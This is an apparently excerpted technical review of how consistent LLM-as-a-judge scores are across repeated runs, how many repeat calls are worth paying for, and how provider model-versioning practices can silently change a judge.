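Completeness scores varied the most and relevance scores generally the least. At temperature 1, Gemini usually repeated its accuracy scores exactly, but on a few questions they jumped between 0 and 1, much as Judge Z's did. Such jumps may have come partly from a rule in the prompt that told judges to give 0 on every criterion if the answer amounted to "I don't know". Some chatbot answers explained at length why the chatbot couldn't help. If a judge applied the rule to such an answer on one run but not the next, the score could move across the whole scale.

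The notebook-grading study *Beyond Unit Tests* also tested the smaller versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which were no steadier than the full-size models:

| Judge | Students with the same total in all five runs | Largest spread for one student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.2% | 1 point |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 47.8% | 3 points |
| GPT-5 | 13.0% | 5 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.0% | 6.5 points |

The 13.0% measures exact agreement on a total, which is a demanding test. The assignment had 26 questions, and a change in the score on any one of them normally changes the total. If each question independently had a 92.5% chance of keeping its score in all five runs, only about 13% of the totals would match. A judge can therefore be fairly consistent on individual questions and still rarely give a student the same total in every run. The spread of up to 6.5 points is more worrying, because a student would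 notice it.

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) had reported unstable verdicts before any of these studies, in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* They asked three judges to pick the best of five answers 100 times per question, changing only the random seed. Agreement among the judges ranged from 0.167 to 1.0 across repetitions, but in half of them it stayed between 0.395 and 0.469.

### How much averages move

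Studies that average scores over many answers report much smaller changes. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, the judge in *MÖVE*, their benchmark of 39 models for the German public sector. They scored 200 answers per task ten times, with the temperature set to 0 and a fixed seed. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1.

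Individual scores were noisier, with a standard deviation that averaged between 0.043 and 0.054, depending on the metric. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the mean of 200 independent scores has a standard error of 0.05/√200, or about 0.0035. A 95% interval is about four standard errors wide, or 0.014, which is in the middle of the reported range.

An interval this narrow can still be too wide to separate neighboring models in a ranking. The 39 models' summarization scores run from 0.46 to 0.78, so neighbors are on average only about 0.008 apart. This comparison is rough because the scores also include metrics that don't use a judge. Dalerci and colleagues therefore advise readers to treat the rankings as broad tiers. They also found that scores for the same answer varied two to four times as much across three judge models as across runs of one judge.

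*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to rate how safely and how helpfully models behave in conversations about images, on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge rescored the same replies from five models three times, and the standard deviation of each model's average was between 0.003 and 0.066. In one of the benchmark's two settings, the safety averages ran from about 2 to above 4, so this noise couldn't change the overall pattern. In the other setting, three of the models were within about 0.07 points of each other, so their order is much less certain.

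GPT-5-mini also had the largest spread in the notebook study. The two results are compatible because one study looked at each student's total and the other averaged ratings over a large set of conversations. A teacher grading individual students can't average the errors over the class.

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three inexpensive judges each graded 200 proofs four times. The standard deviation of their pass/fail agreement rate ranged from 0.011 to 0.024, or about one to two percentage points. The steadiest judge, Gemma, ran almost entirely on one provider's servers, while calls to the least steady, DeepSeek, went to ten different providers. This fits the idea that routing adds noise, but three judges are too few to establish it.

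### How individual changes cancel out

Yorke measured both levels in one experiment. GPT-4.1 compared answers by GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to the same 500 prompts, judging each pair in both orders and averaging the two verdicts. Yorke ran this default setup three times on one day, at temperature 0 and with a fixed snapshot. GPT-4.1 mini's overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100.

In this study, the outcome (win, loss or tie) changed on 21.2% of prompts from one run to another, averaged over the three pairs of runs. Between the first two runs, it changed on 105 prompts, 56 in favor of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favor of o3-mini, so most of the movement canceled out.

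The small remaining difference still changed GPT-4.1 mini's rank when Yorke placed it among 27 other models. The three runs ranked it 11th, 7th and 11th, because several models near it scored within about two points of each other. Ayyagari's results also depend on the judge. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the set of top models stayed the same over all ten runs, although some models in the middle swapped ranks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

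A steady average is therefore good evidence for comparing two clearly different systems, but it provides little evidence about any single verdict. This matters when a team uses verdicts individually, for example to decide which replies need a safety review or to label answers for training.

### Close calls and clear cases

Most flips happen when the judge has little preference between the two answers. For each prompt, Yorke used a separate run to measure how strongly the judge preferred one answer. Where it had no preference, a rerun changed the outcome on 43.4% of prompts. At the two strongest levels of preference, a rerun changed the outcome on only 4.3% and 5.5% of prompts.

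*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that verdict changes were even more concentrated in borderline cases. One of its judges, Jev, returns a probability that an answer meets a criterion. On one set of answers, 2.9% of Jev's verdicts changed at least once in five runs, and all of these had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

The choice of test items can therefore make the same judge look reliable or unreliable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* paired answers of similar quality as a stress test, and the aisev items were also borderline cases. By contrast, *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* used clearly separated replies, and at least half of them got the same score every time, even at temperature 0.5.

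Close calls probably also explain much of the gap between Ayyagari's 0.13% and Yorke's 21.2%. Ayyagari's judges compared ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5, with an early GPT-4 from 2023, so many of those comparisons should have been easy. The judge in Yorke's study scored the two models almost equally. But easy comparisons can't explain the whole gap, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5% to 10% of the time in Ayyagari's study, far more than Haiku.

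The form of the reply may be another reason. Ayyagari's judges returned their verdicts through a fixed form, while Yorke's default judge wrote out its reasoning first. When Yorke asked for the verdict alone, the share of outcomes that changed on a rerun fell to between 2.0% and 7.0%, depending on the other instructions. This fits the earlier point that a long explanation gives a judge more chances to diverge. But with the original criteria, the share of ties also rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, so the judge was steadier partly because it picked a winner less often.

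### Scales and criteria

The same noise can produce very different flip rates on different scales. The shop's judge from the first section gives the headphones answer an average of about 75 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 4. If the scores follow a bell curve, two calls return the same whole number only about 7% of the time. The answer practically always passes if the pass mark is 60, but fails about half the time if the pass mark is 75.

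A fine scale makes exact agreement look poor even when the differences between scores are tiny. A pass/fail scale hides the noise in most answers and exaggerates it in the few near the pass mark. Comparing a flip rate from one study with a standard deviation from another is nearly meaningless unless both studies describe their scales and how close the answers were to any pass mark.

Judges also tend to be more consistent on criteria they can check. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's study, all three judges were more consistent about whether a summary matched its source than about which conversation was better. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found flip rates below 5% for knowledge questions, but as high as 39% for coding with one judge and 32% for reasoning with the other. Each of these categories had only three questions, so the exact percentages mean little. Lau's completeness criterion plausibly fits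 the same pattern, because the judge has to decide what a complete answer would contain.

When judges rated summaries in SummEval, another benchmark in Haldar and Hockenmaier, alpha was very low for fluency. This apparent exception to good repeatability may come from the measure. Fluency is partly a matter of taste, but most machine-written summaries are fluent, and a judge that gives nearly all of them the same high score will have a low alpha for the same reason as Judge X.

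Claude Haiku 4.5's consistency between runs depends on the task. At temperature 0, it was almost perfectly consistent in Ayyagari's pairwise comparisons, but its completeness scores in Lau's study were noisy. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), it rated whether models' replies were misaligned, and 94% of its scores were identical over three runs, also at temperature 0.

### What is known about newer judges

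Most of the judges in these experiments are now old. Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and the Claude 4.5 models from 2025. There is less evidence on their successors, though some of it is encouraging.

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) had three judges each rate answers to 30 questions three times, and measured their consistency with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.92, although a content filter blocked two of its questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.91. GPT-5 scored 0.76 and was least consistent on whether an answer kept to its proper scope. Anthropic's API rejects temperature 0 for Opus 4.7, so that model presumably scored 0.92 with ordinary sampling.

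*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of whether judges check that documents are current, contains an accidental repeat test. The researchers had reused some replies from a pilot and later requested those prompts again. The new replies changed the scores of 7 of GPT-5.5's 1,152 items, 8 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 12 of Claude Opus 4.5's, which is about 1% or less. These percentages include items whose prompts were not repeated, so the rate among repeated items could be higher. The request format had also changed since most of the pilot, so some of the score changes may not have been noise.

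*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports lower consistency, with a language-model judge called Luna giving the same verdict twice on 71 of 82 cases (86.6%). These three tests used two or three runs per item. None of the studies repeated the same run ten or 50 times on a model as recent as Claude Opus 5.5, as was done with the older judges. The results at temperature 0 are also a poor guide to models that no longer accept that setting.

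## How many times should an answer be graded?

One call per answer is usually enough to estimate the average score of a large set of answers. A team that acts on individual scores may need five or fifteen calls per answer, and for the closest cases no number of calls is enough.

### Averages over many answers

If the noise in one call has variance $\sigma^2$ and the calls are independent, the mean of $k$ calls has noise variance $\sigma^2/k$. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of $k$, so halving it takes four times as many calls. When a team averages $n$ answers and grades each one $k$ times, the run noise in the overall mean has variance $\sigma^2/(nk)$. Only the total number of calls matters for run noise, so grading 400 answers once leaves as much of it as grading 100 answers four times.

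The total error is not the same, because the answers themselves differ and another sample would have had another mean. If the scores of different answers vary by $\tau^2$ once run noise is set aside, the variance of the mean is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{nk}$$

With a fixed budget of $B = nk$ calls, this equals $k\tau^2/B + \sigma^2/B$. Each extra repeat increases the first term and does nothing to the second, so $k = 1$ is best. Suppose the shop's answers differ with a standard deviation of 12 points, the run noise is 4 points, and the team can pay for 400 calls:

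| Answers graded | Calls per answer | Standard error from run noise | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| 25 | 16 | 0.20 | 2.41 |

The calculation changes if new answers are expensive, for example because an AI agent works for an hour on each task. If producing one more answer costs $c$ times as much as a judge call, the best number of calls per answer is roughly $(\sigma/\tau)\sqrt{c}$. For the shop, $\sigma/\tau$ is one third, and since calls come in whole numbers, two calls per answer beat one only if an answer costs more than 18 times as much as a call. Repeat calls are also better when there are no more items to add. A team that cares only about its own 50 test questions has no sampling error to reduce, so more calls are the only way to steady the mean.

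*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applied this way of allocating calls to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so the method assigned calls to new questions until all 200 were in use, then to new wordings of the prompt. Moving calls to questions and prompts roughly halved the error. MMLU is scored without a judge, so the size of the gain may not carry over to judged scores, but the order of priorities probably does.

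Some statistics require grading each item more than once. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) works out how best to divide calls between items and repeats for a quantity that combines calls made with several prompts and in both answer orders. Part of that quantity's noise falls faster when each item gets more calls, so the best plan can be to grade fewer items several times each.

These formulas assume that the noise in each call is independent. Scale, a company that evaluates AI agents for businesses, reports that results of identical tests varied by as much as 10% to 15% from day to day. Some of that may have been ordinary run-to-run noise. But a change in the serving stack can shift the scores from every call made that day, so spreading repeats over several days can average out some variation that repeats made within a minute can't.

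### Decisions about one answer

The headphones answer averages 75 over many calls, with a standard deviation of 4. If the pass mark is 78, a single call passes the answer about 23% of the time. The mean of four calls passes it 7% of the time, and the mean of 16 about 0.1%. For a 95% chance of landing on the side of the pass mark where the judge's long-run average lies, a team needs about

$$k = \left(\frac{1.64\,\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

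calls, where $d$ is the distance between that average and the pass mark. A distance of 3 points takes five calls and a distance of 1 point takes 44. If the average sits exactly on the pass mark, the verdict remains a coin toss however often the team repeats it.

Giving every answer 44 calls would be wasteful, since only a few need that many. The team can grade every answer once and regrade only those that score near the pass mark. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) develops a related method, which estimates how noisy each answer's score is and makes more calls for the noisier ones to keep the largest error in the set small. An answer whose scores have a standard deviation of 4 needs 16 times as many calls as one with a standard deviation of 1 to reach the same precision.

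For A-or-B verdicts, the usual way to combine calls is a majority vote. With the earlier example of a judge that prefers A in 80% of calls, two single calls disagree 32% of the time. A majority of five calls goes to A with probability

$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + 5(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 = 0.942$$

so two such majorities disagree with probability 2 × 0.942 × 0.058, or about 11%. The benefit depends heavily on how lopsided the judge's preference is:

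| Chance that one call prefers A | Two single calls disagree | Two majorities of 5 disagree | Two majorities of 15 disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 32.0% | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| 55% | 49.5% | 48.3% | 45.3% |

*The Coin Flip Judge?* estimates that the least stable 28% of its questions need 15 or more calls each for 90% fidelity. If fidelity means that the majority vote matches the judge's long-run preference, the binomial formula gives about the same number for a judge that prefers one answer in two thirds of its calls. When the split is 55/45, even 15 calls do little to show which answer the judge prefers, and a team learns more by recording a tie or asking a person than by paying for more calls.

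### Steady scores that are still wrong

Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit shows that grading an answer repeatedly can do little to improve accuracy. Sunkavalli preregistered the hypotheses and analysis before the main data collection. The study covered 2,377 essays, including the 977 in Portuguese described earlier, which were scored from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were in English, and eleven of the twelve judges graded them under the same conditions. The study took 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

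For the Portuguese essays, the variances translate into points as follows:

| Source of variation | Variance | Typical size on one essay | Typical size in the mean of 977 essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of the judge | 4,048 | 64 points | 64 points |
| Judge's reaction to the essay | 3,471 | 59 points | 1.9 points |
| Judge's reaction to the topic | 245 | 16 points | 5.5 points |
| Run noise | 1,877 | 43 points | 1.4 points |

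Run noise of 43 points matters to a student, and grading the essay three times cuts it to 25. One call per essay already reduces the noise in the mean of all 977 essays to 1.4 points, but that mean still includes the judge's full severity. If a school picks one of these judges at random, the variances above imply that one call typically misses the panel's common score by 98 points. Three calls reduce that to 92, and unlimited calls would reduce it to 88.

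Sunkavalli also calculated each judge's self-consistency, which compares the variance between essays with the judge's own run noise:

$$\phi(k) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}}/k}$$

Nine of the twelve judges reached the target of 0.80 with one call, and the other three, all Amazon Nova models, needed two. This measure makes judges look better when the essays differ a lot, as they did here. Replies were also limited to 100 tokens, which left no room for reasoning before the score, so a judge that writes a long explanation may need more calls.

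Consistent scores were not necessarily accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met the consistency target with one call, yet it scored the Portuguese essays 189 points below the human scores on average. Those human scores came from practice websites and are an imperfect standard. The English essays are a better test because two trained graders scored each one. Even after three calls, the best judge matched the human scores more closely than the two graders matched each other on only one of the four essay sets.

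Besides being too harsh or too lenient, a judge can consistently favor an answer because of its position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges at temperature 0. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both had a test-retest reliability above 0.95, but the share of wins for the answer in a given position was 12.5 and 19.2 percentage points away from an even split, respectively. Taking the majority of five calls with the answers in the same order would make that preference look like solid evidence that one answer is better. A team that can afford two calls per pair should swap the order for the second one.

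### Picking the highest score

Noise is a bigger problem when a team grades several candidates and keeps the best, because the winner is likely to be one whose noise was favorable. With eight equally good candidates, the highest score is on average 1.42 noise standard deviations above the true value. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4 points, the winner's score is on average 5.7 points too high. Averaging four calls per candidate halves this error to 2.8 points.

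Real candidates usually differ somewhat. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how far the measured gain overstates the true one when the team measures the candidates on fresh test items:

$$\text{overstatement} = (1 - h^2)\, s\, \kappa_K$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.42 for eight draws. Suppose the candidates' true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 4, which makes $s$ equal to 5 and $h^2$ equal to 0.36. The winner's measured score is then expected to be 7.1 points above the average candidate's, but its true score only 2.6 points above. With four calls per candidate, the measured lead falls to 5.1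 points and the true lead rises to 3.6, so repeated grading improves both the choice of winner and the estimate of its lead.

A rule that accepts any change with a positive measured gain has the same problem. Suppose an edit to the shop's chatbot makes its answers 2 points worse, and the noise in the measured gain is also 2 points. The measured gain will be positive 16% of the time, and the edit will then look like an improvement of about 1 point. The simplest protection is to grade the winner again with fresh calls and report only the new score. This removes the false gain from run noise, but the winner may also have scored well because of a quirk of the judge that the new calls will repeat.

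Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, tested selection on a task with known right answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted pictures of tables into HTML and revised each result seven times. The same model then scored all eight versions from 0 to 100 at temperature 0, without seeing the correct table. Kim repeated the scoring three times on 39 tables. All three scores were identical for 68.6% of the versions, but the set of top-scoring versions was the same in all three runs for only 41% of the tables.

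That second figure exaggerates the practical problem because the judge gave many ties, and one changed score can alter the list of joint winners. When Kim always took the earliest of the tied versions, all three scorings gave the same winner for 64% of tables. Different versions also often had identical HTML. In a separate experiment with pairwise comparisons, the winner of all four runs was the same version for 20.5% of tables but had the same HTML for 79.5%.

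The choices themselves were poor. On 476 financial tables, the version the judge scored highest was on average worse than the first version. On 272 tables from more varied documents, the judge's choices achieved 20% to 28% of the possible improvement, depending on how Kim broke ties. Kim did not test averages of repeated scores. Averaging would have made the choices steadier but might not have improved them, because the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the correctness of the financial tables was only about 0.10.

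Selecting answers by score often produces ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, a judge gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs, and its scores captured only 21% of the improvement available from choosing the best of four chat answers. Averaging several scores breaks many ties, and *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a convenient way to do this, which is to request eight scores in a single API call and choose the answer with the highest mean. Comparing answers directly in pairs raised the captured improvement for the chat answers from 21% to 61%, but in Kim's study pairwise selection did better than a random choice on one set of tables and worse on the other.

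### Using the judge's probabilities

Lowering the temperature, where the API allows it, is the cheapest alternative to repeated grading. In *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight judges grade the same answers ten times at each of several temperatures. When Qwen3-Next scored chat answers one at a time without writing an explanation, its consistency fell from 0.95 at temperature 0.01 to 0.87 at temperature 1, while its agreement with people stayed at 0.54.

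A more informative method reads the probabilities behind the score. For the shop's judge, with its 55% for "4" and 45% for "3", the team can calculate

$$S = \sum_n n\,p(n) = 4 \times 0.55 + 3 \times 0.45 = 3.55$$

If a judge replies with only a number, a team can calculate its mean score from one call by weighting each possible score by its probability. Averaging more and more calls at temperature 1 would approach the same value. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) studies using this mean instead of the most likely score. For yes-or-no verdicts, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This distinguishes a 51% chance of "yes" from a 99% chance, which a single sampled "yes" can't do.

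Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, compared probability-weighted scores with ordinary ratings from 1 to 10. They checked how often each method gave the higher score to the answer that people or GPT-4 preferred, on average over ten benchmarks:

| Judge | Ordinary rating | Probability-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% |
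| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% |

Prometheus, a model trained as a judge, didn't follow the prompt and produced no usable weighted scores. The gains for the first three judges probably come partly from breaking ties, which the researchers otherwise broke at random. Averaging several ordinary ratings would also break ties, so the table shows only that weighted scores can beat a single call, not that they beat repeated calls. Qwen3's result is a good reason to check the method on labeled examples before relying on it.

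The method needs an API that returns token probabilities. A commercial API may return only the 20 most likely tokens, as *Auditing the Judge* notes, so some valid scores could be missing. It is a bigger obstacle when the judge reasons before scoring, because the uncertainty then lies in the explanation rather than in the score. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports this problem with a judge that had to fill in a reasoning field before its verdict. An earlier attempt without that field failed because the main alternatives to the judge's one-letter reply were punctuation marks and fragments of text. The other verdicts had probabilities below one in 20 billion, too small to show how close the decision was. For a judge that reasons first, repeated calls are still the practical way to see its uncertainty.

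### Several prompts or several judges

Repeating the same prompt can't average out the judge's reaction to its wording. Scale therefore combines the results of three judges given the same task with slightly different prompts, which reduced the variance of its evaluations by at least 50%. But three repeats of one prompt would cut the variance of independent noise by two thirds, and Scale doesn't report how its panel compares with plain repeats. Wording can still matter a great deal. In Sunkavalli's audit, paraphrasing the rubric considerably changed the judges' order from mildest to harshest in English, though it left the order nearly intact in Portuguese. A team that is going to pay for three calls anyway will probably learn more from using three wordings than from repeating one.

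Using different judge models can reduce error more than repeating calls to one judge. With the variances from the Portuguese essays, averaging three calls to one randomly chosen judge leaves a typical error of 92 points relative to the panel's common score. Averaging one call to each of three judges leaves about 57, because it also partly cancels differences in how severe the judges are and which essays they favor. But the twelve judges scored the essays an average of 88 points below the human standard, and adding more judges like them would not remove that gap.

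Anand calculated how many judges a benchmark with 30 items and three runs needs for the differences between systems to reach a conventional reliability of 0.8. For judges like the six current models in the study, one was enough on Arena-Hard, but AlpacaEval 2 needed three and MT-Bench five. A single judge could not reach the target on MT-Bench, however many items it graded. In a comparison that included weaker judges, better instructions reduced the number needed on MT-Bench from 18 to 3. These replaced a generic rubric with the benchmark's own prompt, wider scale and reference answers.

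Reliability in this sense means that judges agree about the systems, and they can agree on a mistake. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The label that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. If the judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, a panel of $k$ judges is worth about

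$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2, and an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth no more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these "errors" may be items on which people reasonably differ, but on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 judges.

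Changing the prompts or raising the temperature to 0.5 barely altered Kohli's result, and asking the judges to reason first made their errors slightly more alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that shared errors were a milder problem among ten open-weight judges, which were worth about 3.5 independent ones on a set of 1,133 answer pairs. Using a different model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors.

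Panels can still be useful. The best single judge in Kohli's study matched or beat the full panel on every dataset, but finding that judge required human labels. On the sentence pairs, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time and the panel 72.0%, so a team without labels would have gained by voting. More careful weighting may add a little. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) combined the judges' score distributions with weights that varied by answer, and beat the strongest single judge in 12 of 16 tests. But Kohli's weighted votes barely improved on a simple majority, so the benefit of weighting seems to depend on the task and the judges. A team with enough human-graded examples to identify its best judge should test that judge alone before paying for a panel.

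## Does a fixed model name guarantee a fixed judge?

A fixed model name does not guarantee a fixed judge. A pinned name usually fixes the weights but rarely fixes the software around them, and on Google's Gemini API it has not always fixed the weights either. Repeated grading cannot correct for these changes.

### What the providers promise

Anthropic's terms are the most explicit. It fixes the weights of each model ID but not the serving stack, and it releases any new version under a new ID. It tells users who notice unexpected behavior on a stable ID that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. In early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was its newest model, Anthropic's documentation more broadly described snapshots with the same date as identical on all platforms and unchanging. The serving software could presumably change then too, so the new wording may only describe the old practice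 more accurately.

OpenAI once promised that pinned models are stable, "meaning that we won't make changes that impact the outputs," according to a 2023 statement quoted by a user in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*. Taken literally, this covers the serving stack as well as the weights, but OpenAI does change the stack. In February 2026 it made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster and said that the weights were unchanged. In May it began keeping stored prompts for 24 hours by default. Either change could alter the rounding in a judge's calculations, although most scores would probably stay the same. OpenAI's notes on *Backward compatibility* recommend that users pin versions and run their own tests, which is sensible with any provider.

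OpenAI often changes which model an alias points to. The alias chat-latest points to the model used in ChatGPT, and OpenAI released or updated it five times between May and October 2026. Aliases that include a version number can change too, as gpt-5.2-chat-latest did in February. When OpenAI pointed gpt-audio-mini to a newer snapshot in January, it kept the old one available under its dated name, so users who noticed the change could switch back.

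Google says stable models on the Gemini API "usually don't change". A "latest" alias switches to each new release, which can be a preview or experimental model, after two weeks' notice by email. For example, gemini-flash-latest switched to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026. Google promises at least two weeks' notice before it deprecates a preview model.

Google also sells its models through Google Cloud, where the rules differ. Google Cloud says a request for a retired model typically returns an error. In May 2026, its list of automatically updated aliases included gemini-2.5-pro, which pointed to a stable version also called gemini-2.5-pro. A team could not tell from that name whether its judge was pinned or would be updated automatically.

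On Microsoft's Azure, a program calls a deployment, which the customer sets up with a model version and an upgrade policy. Microsoft offers three policies for its Standard deployments:

| Upgrade policy | What happens to the judge |
|---|---|
| Upgrade when a new default version becomes available | It changes when Microsoft changes the default, after at least two weeks' notice |
| Upgrade when the current version expires | It changes when the old version retires |
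| No automatic upgrades | It keeps its version until retirement, then returns errors |

The calling program can be identical under all three policies. A deployment might start with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and later use the November version, without anyone editing the code. The third policy is the safest for a judge because it produces errors, which a team notices much sooner than a small shift in scores. A team that inherits a deployment can look up its current version in Microsoft's portal or through the API.

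Amazon Bedrock has a similar rule for models launched since September 7, 2026. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, Amazon does not move customers to another model automatically, and requests fail after the end-of-life date. Amazon gives six months' notice for most models and 45 days for some. During the notice period, existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using the model, so a team that runs its judge only for a quarterly benchmark could lose it before the announced date. The policy covers availability and does not guarantee that the weights or serving software stay fixed.

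A date in a model name therefore identifies a release, which helps with record-keeping and checking retirement notices. It does not prove that the provider still sends requests to that release, or that the servers run the same software as before. A missing date proves nothing either, as claude-sonnet-4-6 shows. Some APIs return the name of the model that answered, and a team should store this name with each score because it can reveal a redirected request, though not a change in the serving stack.

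### Cases on record

The published cases include moved names, new weights and faults in the serving software:

| Case | What changed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, 2020–2023 | The classifier behind a fixed name | Strong, from new scores for old texts |
| GPT-4, March–June 2023 | The snapshot behind an alias | Strong for changed behavior, weak for lost ability |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025 | The model, followed by a rollback | Strong, from OpenAI's account, but without a test of grading |
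| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview, May 2025 | The model behind a dated name | Strong, from Google's changelog and API replies |
| Claude models, August–September 2025 | The serving software | Strong, from Anthropic's account |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September 2026 | The image-processing software | Strong, but OpenAI gave no size for the effect |
| Gemini 3.5 and 3.7 Flash, October 2026 | The models behind stable names | Strong, from Google's changelog |
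| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview, July 2026 | Possibly nothing | Weak, from one user's report |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06, June 2026 | Disputed | Weak, because all calls went through resellers |

### Old texts with new scores

For years, researchers have used Perspective API, a Google toxicity classifier that is about to close, to judge how offensive language models are. It scores texts from 0 to 1, and researchers usually count anything above 0.5 as toxic. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored old texts with the then-current API and compared the new scores with the published ones. The texts were the same, so any difference had to come from the scoring. A classifier doesn't sample tokens as a language model does, so run-to-run noise is unlikely to explain large shifts.

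RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of about 100,000 sentences that were first scored for toxicity before September 2020. When the same sentences were rescored in February 2023, the number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Many of the new scores were clearly better. The question "Are you developing an IoT product" dropped from 0.78 to 0.02, and a sentence introducing an Indonesian football club dropped from 0.87 to 0.01. But even when a judge improves, its new scores aren't comparable with its old ones. A language model tested in 2023 could look less toxic than one tested in 2020 even if both had written the same texts.

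This had already happened on HELM, a Stanford benchmark that then covered 37 language models. HELM scored each model when it joined and left the old scores in place. In April 2023, when HELM was only about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the replies. They found 24 rank changes on one toxicity measure, the share of replies that were toxic, and 21 on another, which takes the most toxic of several replies to each prompt.

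Most of the 24 rank changes happened without a large change in score. Rescoring changed the share of toxic replies for only 13 models, and for some of them only slightly. OpenAI's text-curie-001 improved from 0.107 to 0.090 and climbed from 35th place to 23rd, pushing other models down. Microsoft's TNLGv2 7B fell two places although its score stayed at 0.096 to three decimals. The least toxic models hardly moved, so the error mattered most to someone choosing among lower-ranked models.

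Copied scores cause the same problem in research papers. The paper introducing UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, compared its new scores with scores an earlier paper had published for rival methods. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything together, UDDIA's result for the most toxic replies dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%, but UDDIA compared less well with its rivals than before. The UDDIA paper was only a few months old, and they found no announcement from Perspective that could explain such a large change. Perspective had warned that it could not notify users of every update, and it gave them no way to call an earlier version.

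### Changed behavior and lost ability

The best-known study of a changing language model is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023). In the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy on a test of prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023) that a change in behavior does not necessarily mean a loss of capability. Every number in the original test of identifying primes was prime. The March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "not prime", so neither result showed much about mathematical ability. Many of the June programs failed because GPT-4 had put formatting marks around the code. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added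 composite numbers to the test, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, a smaller drop than before.

The objection is right about ability, but a change in behavior can still alter the scores when GPT-4 is used as a judge. If a new version puts formatting marks around its score and the program that collects the scores can't read them, the program may record a zero for a good judgment. A judge that starts to favor "fail" over "pass" on uncertain cases also changes the results, whether or not it has become less capable. Users could avoid this change because OpenAI offered the March and June versions as separate snapshots, so the risk fell on those who used the alias gpt-4.

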